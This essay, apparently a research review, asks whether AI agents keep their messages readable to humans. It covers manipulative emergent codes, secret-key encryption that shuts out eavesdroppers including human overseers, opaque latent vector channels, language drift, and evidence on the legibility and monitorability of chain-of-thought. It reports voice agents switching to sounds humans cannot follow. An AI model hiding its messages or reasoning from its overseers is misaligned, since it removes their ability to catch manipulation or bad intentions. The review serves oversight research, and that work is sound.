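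The theory describes players who have settled into a stable pattern, with a manager who knows the agent's bias and allows for it. Agents that are still learning may not have reached that point. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) studies neural networks in this situation. It reports that earlier work had only negative results for competing agents that learned to communicate by standard methods. In its game, the speaker and the listener each have a target on a circle. The listener picks a point, and each player does better the closer that point is to its own target. The angle between the targets measures the conflict, from 0° when the players' interests are identical to 180° when they are opposed.

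The networks did learn to communicate when their interests were partly opposed, but their messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none from about 120°. The pattern in the table fits the researchers' summary that communication is proportional to cooperation, though networks trained by trial and error have no theory of the game to guide them.

They also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the speaker's message shifts the listener's choice to benefit the speaker at the listener's expense. Agents that sent continuous messages conveyed more than agents limited to discrete symbols, but their exchanges also became manipulative. Andreas and colleagues counted two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief. By that standard, an overseer who read a faithful translation of a manipulative message would come away with the same false belief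 as the listener. To catch the manipulation, the overseer would have to compare what the agent said with what it had observed.

### When a rival team is listening

Competition between teams is different, because the members of each team still want the same outcome. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies two teams of two agents. In each team, one agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. Its partner has to find out two of these attributes by asking questions over several rounds, using symbols that start with no meaning.

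The researchers linked the teams in three ways. A team that failed lost 10 points if its rival also failed, but 100 if the rival succeeded. A team could also overhear its rival's conversation, and in some versions it knew the rival's object and task. During the final tests, the researchers replaced everything overheard with zeros, so that a team couldn't do better by having more information. They also trained a single team under the harsher penalty, to check whether the penalty alone explained any improvement.

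Liang and colleagues report that competing teams developed their codes faster and were more accurate on unfamiliar objects. Their codes were also more informative and more compositional, meaning that parts of a message stood for parts of the meaning. Compositionality should help a translator. If objects had three attributes with four possible values each, a fully compositional code would need only 12 words to describe all 64 objects, instead of 64 unrelated labels.

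The rivalry in this experiment was mild, however. Each team had its own object to identify, so a team didn't learn its own answer by overhearing its rival. *Emergent Communication under Competition* similarly notes that the two teams aren't competing for the same reward. Liang and colleagues distinguish competition for performance, which they studied, from competition for a fixed amount of resources, where one team's gain is another's loss.

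If the teams wanted the same prize, each would have a reason to keep its messages secret from the other. Suppose two partners report steps on the eight-step gauge and share a secret number from 0 to 7, chosen at random each round. The speaker adds the number to the step, starting again from 1 after 8, and the listener subtracts it to recover the step. An eavesdropper without the secret learns nothing, since every step is equally likely whatever the message is. Overhearing more messages would not help a translator, but anyone with the partners' secret numbers could read them all.

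Neither experiment tested a case like this, which is the clearest way conflict between agents could produce unreadable codes. It requires a rival who can listen in, something to lose by being understood, and a secret that the partners can share. The listener that the agents have a reason to shut out might be a human overseer, but then the problem is that the agents' goals conflict with ours, which better translation methods wouldn't fix.

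### Why developers might give up words

Today, teams of agents built on language models mostly write to each other in ordinary text, which is inefficient because of the way these models work. This gives developers a reason to give up readable messages even if their agents never disagree.

For each token, every layer of a language model produces two vectors called a key and a value, in addition to the vector it passes to the next layer. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. The model stores the keys and values in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

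When one agent sends another a written message, the sender has to produce the text one token at a time, running the whole model for each one. The receiver then has to process all of those tokens and build its own vectors from them. A latent channel skips part of this work by handing over the vectors themselves. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of eighteen such methods, sorts them mainly by what the sender passes on:

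- **Embeddings**, the vectors that enter the first layer. A sender can blend the embeddings of several candidate words in proportion to their probabilities, instead of choosing one word.
- **Hidden states**, the vectors that come out of a layer, which reflect what the model has worked out from the context so far.
- **KV caches**, which let the receiver continue as if it had read the sender's context itself.

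The other attraction of vectors is their capacity. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,950 tokens. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding that people speak at about 39 bits per second in 17 different languages. At that rate, a person would need about 28 minutes to convey 65,536 bits.

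But this capacity is only an upper limit. A hidden state holds a lot that is irrelevant to the receiver, and slightly different vectors may affect the receiver in the same way. Comparing a whole vector with a single token also exaggerates the gap, since a written message usually has many tokens. The capacity matters because an agent that can send only one word has to choose what is worth saying, and being able to send a whole cache removes that pressure.

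In *The Latent Space*, a broad survey of models that compute with vectors instead of text, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give similar reasons for the growing interest. They argue that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning keep the text coherent and add little substance. They also acknowledge that people can't read the vectors directly, since the individual numbers don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

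Speed alone doesn't make a code untranslatable. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents speaking English discovered that they were both AI systems and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Engineers designed the protocol for such sounds, so a computer that knows it can decode them. The vectors in a latent channel have no such protocol, because they got their meaning from training.

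### How much faster and better are latent channels?

*HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the savings, using a system that divides each message into two parts. An agent first produces six vectors that stand in for its explanation, then states its answer in a few words of ordinary text. Three agents answered multiple-choice questions in two rounds, reading each other's messages in between. The questions came from eight collections covering common sense, science and medicine.

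The researchers compared this system with two others trained on the same data. One used only text, and the other passed only vectors between agents and produced text in the final round. The accuracy in the table is the average for a single agent.

| Trained agents | Tokens per question | Seconds per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 505 | 5.47 | 58.40% |
| Vectors and short text | 72 | 1.47 | 57.83% |
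| Vectors only until the final round | 57 | 0.70 | 56.17% |

The mixed system was nearly four times as fast as the text-only one and about half a percentage point less accurate, while the fastest system lost about two points. The token counts seem to treat a vector as one token, so they measure steps of computation, not information. A company serving millions of users would have a strong reason to want these savings. But the experiments used models with only 1 or 3 billion parameters, and the method doesn't yet work with vLLM, a common tool for running language models at scale.

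However, developers can get much of the speedup by training agents to write briefly, which still leaves people text to read. Agents that exchanged ordinary English without special training took 13.15 seconds per question and averaged about 49% accuracy. Training them on text alone cut the time to 5.47 seconds and raised accuracy to 58%. The mixed system saved another four seconds.

Words also seemed to help the agents themselves. When the researchers stopped the mixed system from using text in the first round, its accuracy fell from 57.83% to 50.28%, and about 6% of its outputs had the wrong format. They suggest that the short text keeps agents on track from one round to the next. The comparison is a little unfair because the system had trained with both text and vectors, but agents trained to use only vectors until the final round also did slightly worse than the mixed system.

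The evidence that latent channels make agents more accurate is weaker than the evidence that they make them faster. One of the best-known systems, LatentMAS, passes an agent's KV cache to the next agent in a sequence. Across nine benchmarks, its reported average accuracy gain was 2.8% over the same agents communicating in text. This gain could come from the content of the messages, from the extra computation that produced them, or from a general effect that a cache from any source would have on the receiver.

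### How much of the gain comes from the message?

The 2026 audits build on an older problem in emergent communication. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found agents whose messages revealed what they were about to do but had no effect on the other agent or on the outcome. To find out whether a receiver uses a message, researchers therefore have to change the message and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

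Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this to LatentMAS in July 2026. They used two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the receiver's accuracy in three conditions:

1. The receiver gets no message.
2. The receiver gets a message that the sender produced for a different question from the same test.
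3. The receiver gets the message for the question it is answering.

The difference between the first two is the effect of getting any message, even one about something else. The difference between the last two is the additional effect of the right message's content. These two parts add up to the total effect, and the table shows each in percentage points for grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) and competition maths (MATH-500).

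| Test | Model size | Questions | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another question | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8 billion | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4 billion | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
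| MATH-500 | 8 billion | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On competition maths, more than half of the smaller model's gain remained when it got a message about the wrong problem, as did about four-fifths of the larger model's. On grade-school maths, the total effect on the smaller model was close to zero only because the benefit of the message nearly cancelled out the harm from its intrusion. These totals compare getting a message with getting no message, not with getting text, so they don't show that vectors work better than words.

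The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50. Zhang and Emu also gave the receiver a message it had produced itself with the same amount of computation. On grade-school maths, the smaller model did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so the content may have been useful even though a second agent wasn't needed. On competition maths, the larger model did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own. The audit shows that you can't tell what a latent message does from accuracy alone, but it doesn't settle how large the effect of the content usually is.

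*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), a larger audit of the same system, explains some of the variation. It used 500 questions in each condition and repeated every test with different random choices. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could have solved the problem alone, replacing the right cache with one from another question changed the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by at most about 1.5 points. The results ruled out an effect as large as 2.8 points, a figure taken from LatentMAS's own reported gain. In a test of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. When the cache was filled with random numbers on the same scale as the real ones, the receiver got every question wrong, so it evidently needed a cache from a real question, though it hardly mattered which one.

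They then built a task that the receiver couldn't do alone. The sender was given four made-up facts, each pairing one nonsense word with another, and the receiver had to say which word went with a given one. With the right cache, the 8-billion-parameter model answered every question correctly. With a cache that held no relevant facts, it was right 23–25% of the time, about chance for four options. When it got the cache for another question, nearly two-thirds of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so it was relying on the cache's contents. The result was the same when the facts appeared in short prose paragraphs.

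Latent channels can therefore carry content, and agents use it when they have no other source. Most real teams probably resemble this second case more than the benchmarks, because a developer usually divides a job among agents so that each can work with different material. But text can carry private facts too, since the receiver also answered every question correctly when the researchers put those facts in its prompt as text. Cheng and colleagues don't treat this as a comparison between channels, because the text version changed other things about the prompt. Still, the result gives no reason to think words were a bottleneck in this task.

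Some latent channels carry much less information than their capacity suggests. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, and the receiver was right 32% of the time, compared with 23% when it got the wrong cache. They detected no benefit from the right cache with C2C, which uses a trained link between two different models. They tested only the published version of each system, and their made-up facts may not suit every design.

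### Reading messages that have no words

The colour codes stayed simple partly because a discrete channel made information hard to send. Competition for speed gives developers a reason to replace that channel with a latent one, and we can't assume that agents communicating through a latent channel will arrive at efficient codes.

Limits on message size could restore some of that constraint. A full KV cache is large and takes time to move between machines, so developers also have reasons to compress it. Zhang and Emu cite work in which compressed caches did as well as full ones on several benchmarks. In the system that Mou and colleagues built, two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation among the vectors, so the vectors seem to use only part of the space available. Vectors for questions on similar subjects also lay close together. A narrow latent channel might therefore push agents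 to send only what matters, as noise did in the colour game of Kågebäck and colleagues. But none of this work measured whether the compressed messages group things as people do.

A latent message isn't necessarily untranslatable either. The neuralese that Andreas and colleagues translated also consisted of lists of numbers, and their translations worked well in the colour game. But an overseer can't read a latent message directly, and translating it takes research, because someone has to build and check tools for each system.

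The replacement test is one such tool, and it can show what a message conveys without translating it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) used it on models that write by repeatedly revising a whole draft instead of adding one word at a time. Two agents each had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question, and one sent the other a message made of four vectors of 128 numbers each. The receiver answered correctly 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message meant for a different question.

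In another task, one agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the other had the table of codes but didn't know which slot mattered. When the researchers swapped an entry in the table, the first agent's answer changed to the new code every time. An overseer could test a suspicion the same way, for example by changing the price one purchasing agent has seen and checking whether its partner's bid changes. But an overseer can only test for things they think of, while reading a written message can reveal something nobody suspected.

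In the mixed system that Mou and colleagues built, agents give their explanations in vectors and their conclusions in words. An overseer can read the final answer, but not the explanation of why an agent recommended it. The same agents can also write their explanations out in full when the researchers require it, but this doesn't prove that the written version matches what the vectors would have conveyed to the other agents. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors remain opaque.

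### Reasons to keep messages readable

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep agents communicating in words. Auditors can check a log of written messages, and engineers can consult it when something goes wrong. Latent channels are harder to audit because they leave no such log. To learn whether one agent had told another anything useful, researchers had to rerun hundreds of questions with swapped messages, and they still didn't find out what the messages meant.

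Text also lets agents from different makers work together. Liu points out that a latent channel requires access to the inner workings of both models, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't give each other. The models must also have compatible internal spaces or a trained link between them. Mou and colleagues trained such a link between small models from two different families, but someone has to build one for each pair. Their system could work with ordinary agents because it kept a text channel. Agents that book travel or negotiate purchases across companies are likely to need a text channel for the foreseeable future, since neither side controls the other's model.

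Liu concludes that text works better where people need to interpret the messages or supervise the work, or where different organisations have to cooperate. Latent channels work better when the agents are tightly coupled, share an internal space, need to be fast, and exchange intermediate messages that the user doesn't need to see. Agents inside a single company's product could easily meet all these conditions. But a supervisor may need to see messages that a user doesn't, because intermediate messages are where an agent would mention a doubt or a shortcut that never reaches the final answer.

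How these forces balance depends on who is harmed when nobody can read the messages. If the customer is harmed, as a bank might be when it has to explain a decision to a regulator, the customer can refuse to buy the faster product. If the public is harmed, the company that drops readable messages keeps the savings and suffers little of the harm, and its rivals come under pressure to follow. In that case market demand won't keep messages readable, and readability would depend on regulation or on agreement between developers.

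Some researchers have asked developers not to let this happen by default. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that the reasoning that models write out in words gives people an unusual but fragile opportunity to notice bad intentions. They recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect this opportunity, and warned that models that reason in a latent space might not need to write their reasoning down. They were writing about a single model's reasoning, but the same argument applies to messages between agents. However, a company that ignores their recommendation can gain an advantage in speed.

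We can't tell from these experiments whether any frontier company has already deployed a latent channel. The experiments used open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, and the researchers could inspect and change everything that passed between the agents. A company that runs its own models has the same access, but its customers see only the text that the product returns, which would look the same whether the agents had exchanged sentences or vectors. To find out, outsiders would need disclosure from the company or an auditor with access to the system.

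## Do agents trained on human text keep human language?

The players of the naming games begin with no words, so any resemblance to human language has to arise during the game. Developers first train today's leading AI models to predict an enormous amount of human text, then reward them for doing tasks well. By then the models already have words for nearly everything people talk about, so the question is whether human language lasts through the later training.

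When a code moves away from the human language it began as, researchers call this *language drift*. Some drift only changes *style*. The agent prefers different words or arranges them differently, but the words keep their meanings. Some is *shorthand*, which leaves out whatever the intended reader can fill in, so an outsider may need to know the context. The most troublesome form is a *changed meaning*. Suppose two agents reporting on the eight-step gauge first use "low" for steps 1–4, as people do, and training moves the word to steps 3–6. A person who reads "low" now forms a belief as far from the right one as if they had read nothing, and has no obvious reason to look for a translation, as they would with an invented word like "zop".

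### Agents that start with English colour words

The closest experiment to this situation is in *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025), a framework for simulating how words change their meanings. It builds on a game that people had played in English. The speaker saw three colour chips and described one of them, and the listener had to pick it out. The researchers took about 12,400 successful rounds in which the speaker had used a single word, and used them to teach a Speaker network to produce the human word and a Listener network to pick the right chip from that word. The two networks then played the game with each other for reward, with new sets of colours and no human words to imitate.

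People in these games chose words to suit the other chips. They called one chip "green" when it appeared beside a grey and a blue, but "sage" when the other two chips were also green. The networks partly learned to do this, using more specific words in harder rounds, as long as Speaker was shown the other two chips during at least one stage of its training.

After learning from the human examples, Speaker gave the same word as the person 79% of the time in rounds it hadn't seen, which is a good score because people don't always agree. But it used only about 13 colour words, while the people had used 49. Playing the game raised the number of colour words to about 35 and made communication more successful. By these measures, the game made the agents more like people.

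The meanings of the words, however, moved away from human usage. To measure this drift, the researchers averaged the CIELAB coordinates of all the chips that the agents called, say, "olive", did the same for people, and took the distance between the two averages. The average distance across the words the agents used rose from 20.3 before the games to 47.3 afterwards. For comparison, black and white are 100 units apart. Agents whose Speaker never saw the other chips drifted about as far.

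Zhang and colleagues give examples from two Speakers that trained only on hard rounds. When the other chips were easy to rule out, both Speakers kept the words "green", "purple" and "red" for the three colours shown. When the other chips were similar to the target, the words changed. For the chip people called "sage", one Speaker went from "olive" to "purple" and the other from "olive" to "gray". For a chip people called "mauve", one Speaker went from "brown" to "teal" and the other from "brown" to "concrete". The reward doesn't prevent this, since two agents that change the meaning of "teal" together win as often as before.

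In a milder change, "pink" covered a narrower range of colours in agents trained on hard rounds than in agents trained on easy ones. A reader could cope with this, as they could with a boundary that moves because some meanings come up more often.

### Bringing the categories back

The agents' categories also became ragged. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, report that the regions of colour covered by the agents' words were often highly non-convex, meaning that colours lying between two examples of "green" might get some other name. To put a number on this, they took the *convex hull* of each word, which is the smallest convex region containing all the colours that get the word, and worked out how much of that region the word really covers:

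convexity = (1/T) Σ |c| / |hull(c)|

Here T is the number of words, |c| is the number of colours a word covers, |hull(c)| is the number of colours in its hull, and the sum runs over all the words. On the gauge, "zop" covers steps 3–6 and its hull is the same four steps, so it scores 1. The machine's other word covers steps 1, 2, 7 and 8, but its hull is the whole scale, so it scores 0.5. The average is 0.75. A language with one word for everything would score 1.

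The researchers suspected two causes. A Speaker with a single partner can fall into habits that only that partner understands, which psychologists call *conceptual pacts*. And some words are rare in the human examples, so the networks may have learned them badly. The researchers tested the first idea by having the Speaker play with 5 or 30 Listeners in turn, each of which had separately learned English colour words from the human examples. They tested the second by repeating the examples of rare words until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples.

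| Training | Listeners | Minimum examples per word | Rounds won | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | none | no minimum | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Examples, then games | 1 | no minimum | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Examples, then games | 1 | 200 | 94% | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| Examples, then games | 5 | no minimum | 93% | 23.6 | 0.28 | 42.0 |
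| Examples, then games | 30 | no minimum | 92% | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| Examples, then games | 30 | 100 | 92% | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| Examples, then games | 30 | 200 | 93% | 37.2 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | | | | 49.0 | 0.32 | |

Games with one Listener raised success from 87% to 94% but cut convexity from 0.60 to 0.24, somewhat below the 0.32 that people's own words score. With 30 Listeners, convexity rose to 0.31. Adding practice on rare words raised it to 0.37, and Zhang and colleagues judged that combination the most human-like overall because it also enlarged the vocabulary. Doubling the practice lowered convexity again, probably because more words divide the colours into smaller and more broken pieces.

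The drift column is less encouraging. Drift was highest with thirty Listeners and no extra practice, even though every new Listener arrived with colour words learned from people, which might have pulled Speaker back towards English. The researchers suggest that playing with a group increases the pressure for a code that is consistent within the group, which needn't be the human one. Extra practice on rare words reduced drift, but even the lowest figure after the games was more than double the figure before them.

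Convexity and drift detect different faults. If "low" came to mean steps 5–8, its meaning would be perfectly convex but completely wrong. Conversely, "zop" and its partner both average 4.5, so comparing averages would not distinguish them. The evidence for private pacts is indirect, because it comes from the effect of adding Listeners, not from testing a trained Speaker with an unfamiliar Listener.

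These networks learned English from 12,400 single words, a tiny amount compared with what a leading model is trained on. The effect of extra practice suggests that a word drifts less when an agent has learned it better. If so, a leading model's common words should be fairly safe from drift, and its rare and technical words less so.

### An older experiment with whole sentences

Researchers had observed language drift before these colour studies. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues found that agents trained to negotiate in English soon drifted away from it when rewarded for the deals they made. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, then designed a game that let them measure the drift exactly.

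In their game, one network translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together on 30,000 picture captions, rewarding them only for the quality of the German. The English was therefore a message between two agents. Every caption also existed in English, so the researchers could compare the message with what a person had written. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher means closer to the human version.

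| Further training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks, rewarded for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Both, with rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

With no other reward, the German improved by about 8 points while the English lost more than half its score. But most of the improvement didn't depend on drift, since training only the second network, which left the English unchanged, gained 6 of the 8 points.

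The drifted messages contained both shorthand and changed meanings. They were very repetitive, and they kept nouns and verbs better than small grammatical words, which the second network mostly didn't need. One model also began to write "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English version contained "child", although nothing in its training data linked the two words. The second network still produced the German word for child, but a person reading the English would have pictured someone else.

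Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added the judgment of a language model trained on ordinary English, so that the first network's reward became

log p(German | message) + β log p(message)

where p(German | message) is the probability that the second network gives to the correct German, p(message) is how likely the message is as English, and β sets the weight of the second term. This made the messages much more fluent. But fluency alone can't guarantee the meaning. To make the point, the researchers imagine an agent that reports two elephants and a lion with a sentence about democracy, which is excellent English. In a real example, the message about an old man in a black jacket read well but left out "black", and the colour was missing from the German too. The network trained without the remedy had sent a garbled message that kept the colour.

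The second remedy added a reward for messages that a separate network could match to the picture. This reward ties the words to something outside the conversation, and combining it with the language model gave the best results. The researchers found no swapped words like "punk" in these messages.

The constrained agents also did better at the task than the free ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by leaving the agents fewer possible codes to search through. If constraints also helped in real jobs, developers would have a selfish reason to keep agents' messages readable. In this game, though, the second network had learned to translate from real English, so receiving some was bound to help it. Agents that had trained together for much longer might gain less from the constraints.

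Later work tried to separate learning a language from learning to use it. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman taught a model language from human picture captions, and used games between agents only to teach it what to say. In one version, the captioning model proposes several captions and the game trains the agent only to choose among them. Each candidate comes from a model of human language, so the agent has far less room to invent a language of its own.

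*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) instead alternates between training on the task and learning by imitation, starting from a model trained on human data. It borrows from the practice of teaching a code to successive generations, which also helped in the colour games. In its experiments, this approach kept grammar intact and solved the task better than standard methods. Brandizzi describes a combined version that continues to train the agents on human examples while they play.

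All of these remedies give the agents an incentive to sound human in addition to the task reward. When the agents were rewarded only for the task, they quickly drifted away from human language.

### Colour words in large language models

Large language models offer a more direct test of what human text teaches, because researchers can ask them to name colours. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) did this with 39 models from six families in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*. They gave each model the 330 chips, either as red, green and blue values or as coloured squares, and had it name each chip from a fixed list of English colour terms. They then measured how far each model's naming system fell below the Information Bottleneck limit and how closely it matched English speakers' naming of the same chips.

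Many of the models had simpler colour vocabularies than English speakers do, even though they were trained on vast amounts of English. Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model named colours much as English speakers do and with similar efficiency. But large models did not always do this well, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did poorly on both counts. Two other models divided up the colours more like languages in the World Color Survey than like English.

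Imel and Zaslavsky tracked one model, Olmo 2, during its training. Its resemblance to English rose only slightly while it learned to predict text, and the largest gain came in the next stage, when its developers trained it to follow instructions. Further training can therefore bring a model's words closer to human usage. However, instruction training typically relies on examples of good answers, whereas agents in a naming game get only a reward for success.

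Studies of other models found the same mixture of broad agreement and local differences:

- **GPT-4.** It had 15 colour names to choose from. According to *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), "turquoise" was its main choice for 46 chips, compared with 15 chips for people. A reader who sees the word should therefore imagine a wider range of colours than usual.
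- **Models that take pictures as input.** Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, compared six small models with human naming. On the 111 chips that people name most consistently, the models agreed with people 83–100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with computer models of human naming only 64–83% of the time. In a larger test with free choice of words, 21 terms common to the models made up about two-thirds of all answers. Several models made finer distinctions by adding words like "light" and "dark", which any English speaker would understand. The researchers didn't measure how efficient the vocabularies were.

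Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether the models were only copying English. They gave a model a few dozen examples that paired colours with made-up words such as "Tovo", had it name all 330 chips, and used a sample of its answers as the examples for the next round. The first names were random, and the instructions referred to "features" rather than colours. The four large models they tested reorganised the random names into systems close to the efficiency limit within about four rounds, and the systems became more like human ones. Gemini's systems covered the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while the other models settled on simpler ones.

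Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories that goes beyond imitation, but one of their results suggests that human text still contributed. A follow-up test used circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini struggled when given these two measurements as numbers and needed pictures instead. They think this is because people online describe colours with numbers but don't describe circles that way. If so, Gemini probably used what it had learned about colour codes in the colour experiment, even though nobody told it that the features were colours.

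For translation, the source of the bias matters less than the result, which is that a model tends to give a new word with no settled meaning a compact meaning that a person could learn. But the models in this experiment weren't rewarded for completing a task, so we don't know whether the tendency survives the pressures that turned "olive" into "purple".

### Conventions in groups of models

Language models can also settle on words with each other without any further training. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents played a simple naming game. In each round, the program paired two agents, and each picked a name from the same list, such as letters of the alphabet. They gained points if they picked the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its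 own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group.

Whole groups nevertheless came to use a single name. Groups favoured some names even when an agent on its own showed no preference, so luck alone didn't decide which name won. Agents that always used a new name could also convert the rest of the group if there were enough of them, and the number needed depended heavily on the model.

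The names in this game stood for nothing, so no word changed its meaning. The models didn't change either, since the convention existed only in the agents' record of recent rounds. Anyone with a log of the rounds could work out the convention. But the experiment shows that agents can end up with a convention that nobody designed and no single agent preferred.

People constantly develop shorthand with each other. Xie and Alanwar recount a classic study in which pairs of people repeatedly described abstract figures to each other. A description that began as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front became "the ice skater" after a few rounds. Xie and Alanwar also describe drawing games in which partners' sketches turn into arbitrary marks that nobody outside the pair can read. Such shorthand is easy to decipher from the whole conversation but hard to decipher from only the end of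 it. Agents that work on a project for days will presumably produce a lot of it, so a supervisor who samples their latest messages may need the earlier ones as well.

### How leading models write

Developers train today's strongest models to reason in writing before they answer, and reward them mainly for correct answers. Like the English in the translation game, this written reasoning begins as human language, but the reward depends mainly on something else.

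The clearest early evidence came from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, without first training it to imitate human-written reasoning. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages. Mixing languages is a change of style, because each word keeps its ordinary meaning and a bilingual reader can follow it. Even so, DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to make the released model easier to read, by adding readable examples and a reward for staying in one language.

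An outside study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), examined a wider range of models. Of its 14 reasoning models, all except Anthropic's Claude models produced some reasoning that neither people nor other AI models could easily follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Their reasoning was less legible on harder questions. When Jose made models answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to help. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, less legible reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer. Some of it may be a by-product of training, like the repeated words in the translation game.

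Changed meanings are harder to establish, because an odd word may be a slip. The best-known case is OpenAI's model o3. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, reported that o3's reasoning contained ordinary English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in places where their usual meanings didn't fit. These words are more like "punk" than "the ice skater", because a reader can't recover their meanings by filling in missing words. The reader has to see how the model uses each word in many places, which is also the kind of evidence needed to translate an invented code.

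Models also often use ordinary shorthand. In July 2025, OpenAI published proofs from an experimental model that had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The proofs consist largely of clipped sentences with few articles. They are tiring to read, but a mathematician can follow them.

How much these changes in language matter depends on whether a reader still forms the right belief. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), from OpenAI, tested something close to this by measuring how well one AI model could predict facts about another's behaviour from its written reasoning. It found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning made it easier. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make monitoring much harder. So a model can write in an odd style and still be understood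 on the points a monitor asks about. Separate research has found that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning can teach them to leave that content out.

These measurements date from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models with more training on tasks. The measurements also concern reasoning that a model writes for itself. When a model writes to another agent, the reader has to understand the message, which should keep it closer to ordinary language if the reader is a different company's model. This has much less effect if one company trains both agents jointly, because their usage can change together.

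Human usage is also changing. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT became abruptly more common in people's spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Where models and people influence each other's style, the two may stay close even as both change. But that influence is unlikely to help with a word like "illusions" in o3's reasoning, since developers mostly don't show people the full reasoning, which gives them little chance to pick up the new meaning.

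The colour experiments suggest another precaution, which is to score agents' messages partly by whether a fixed model of an English reader understands them. In the NeLLCom-Lex games, the Listeners adapted along with the Speaker, so even thirty of them, all taught from human examples, didn't stop the words' meanings from shifting. A fixed reader wouldn't adapt, so an agent that used "olive" for purple would lose points every time. A similar reward in the translation game, for matching the picture, improved both the English and the German.
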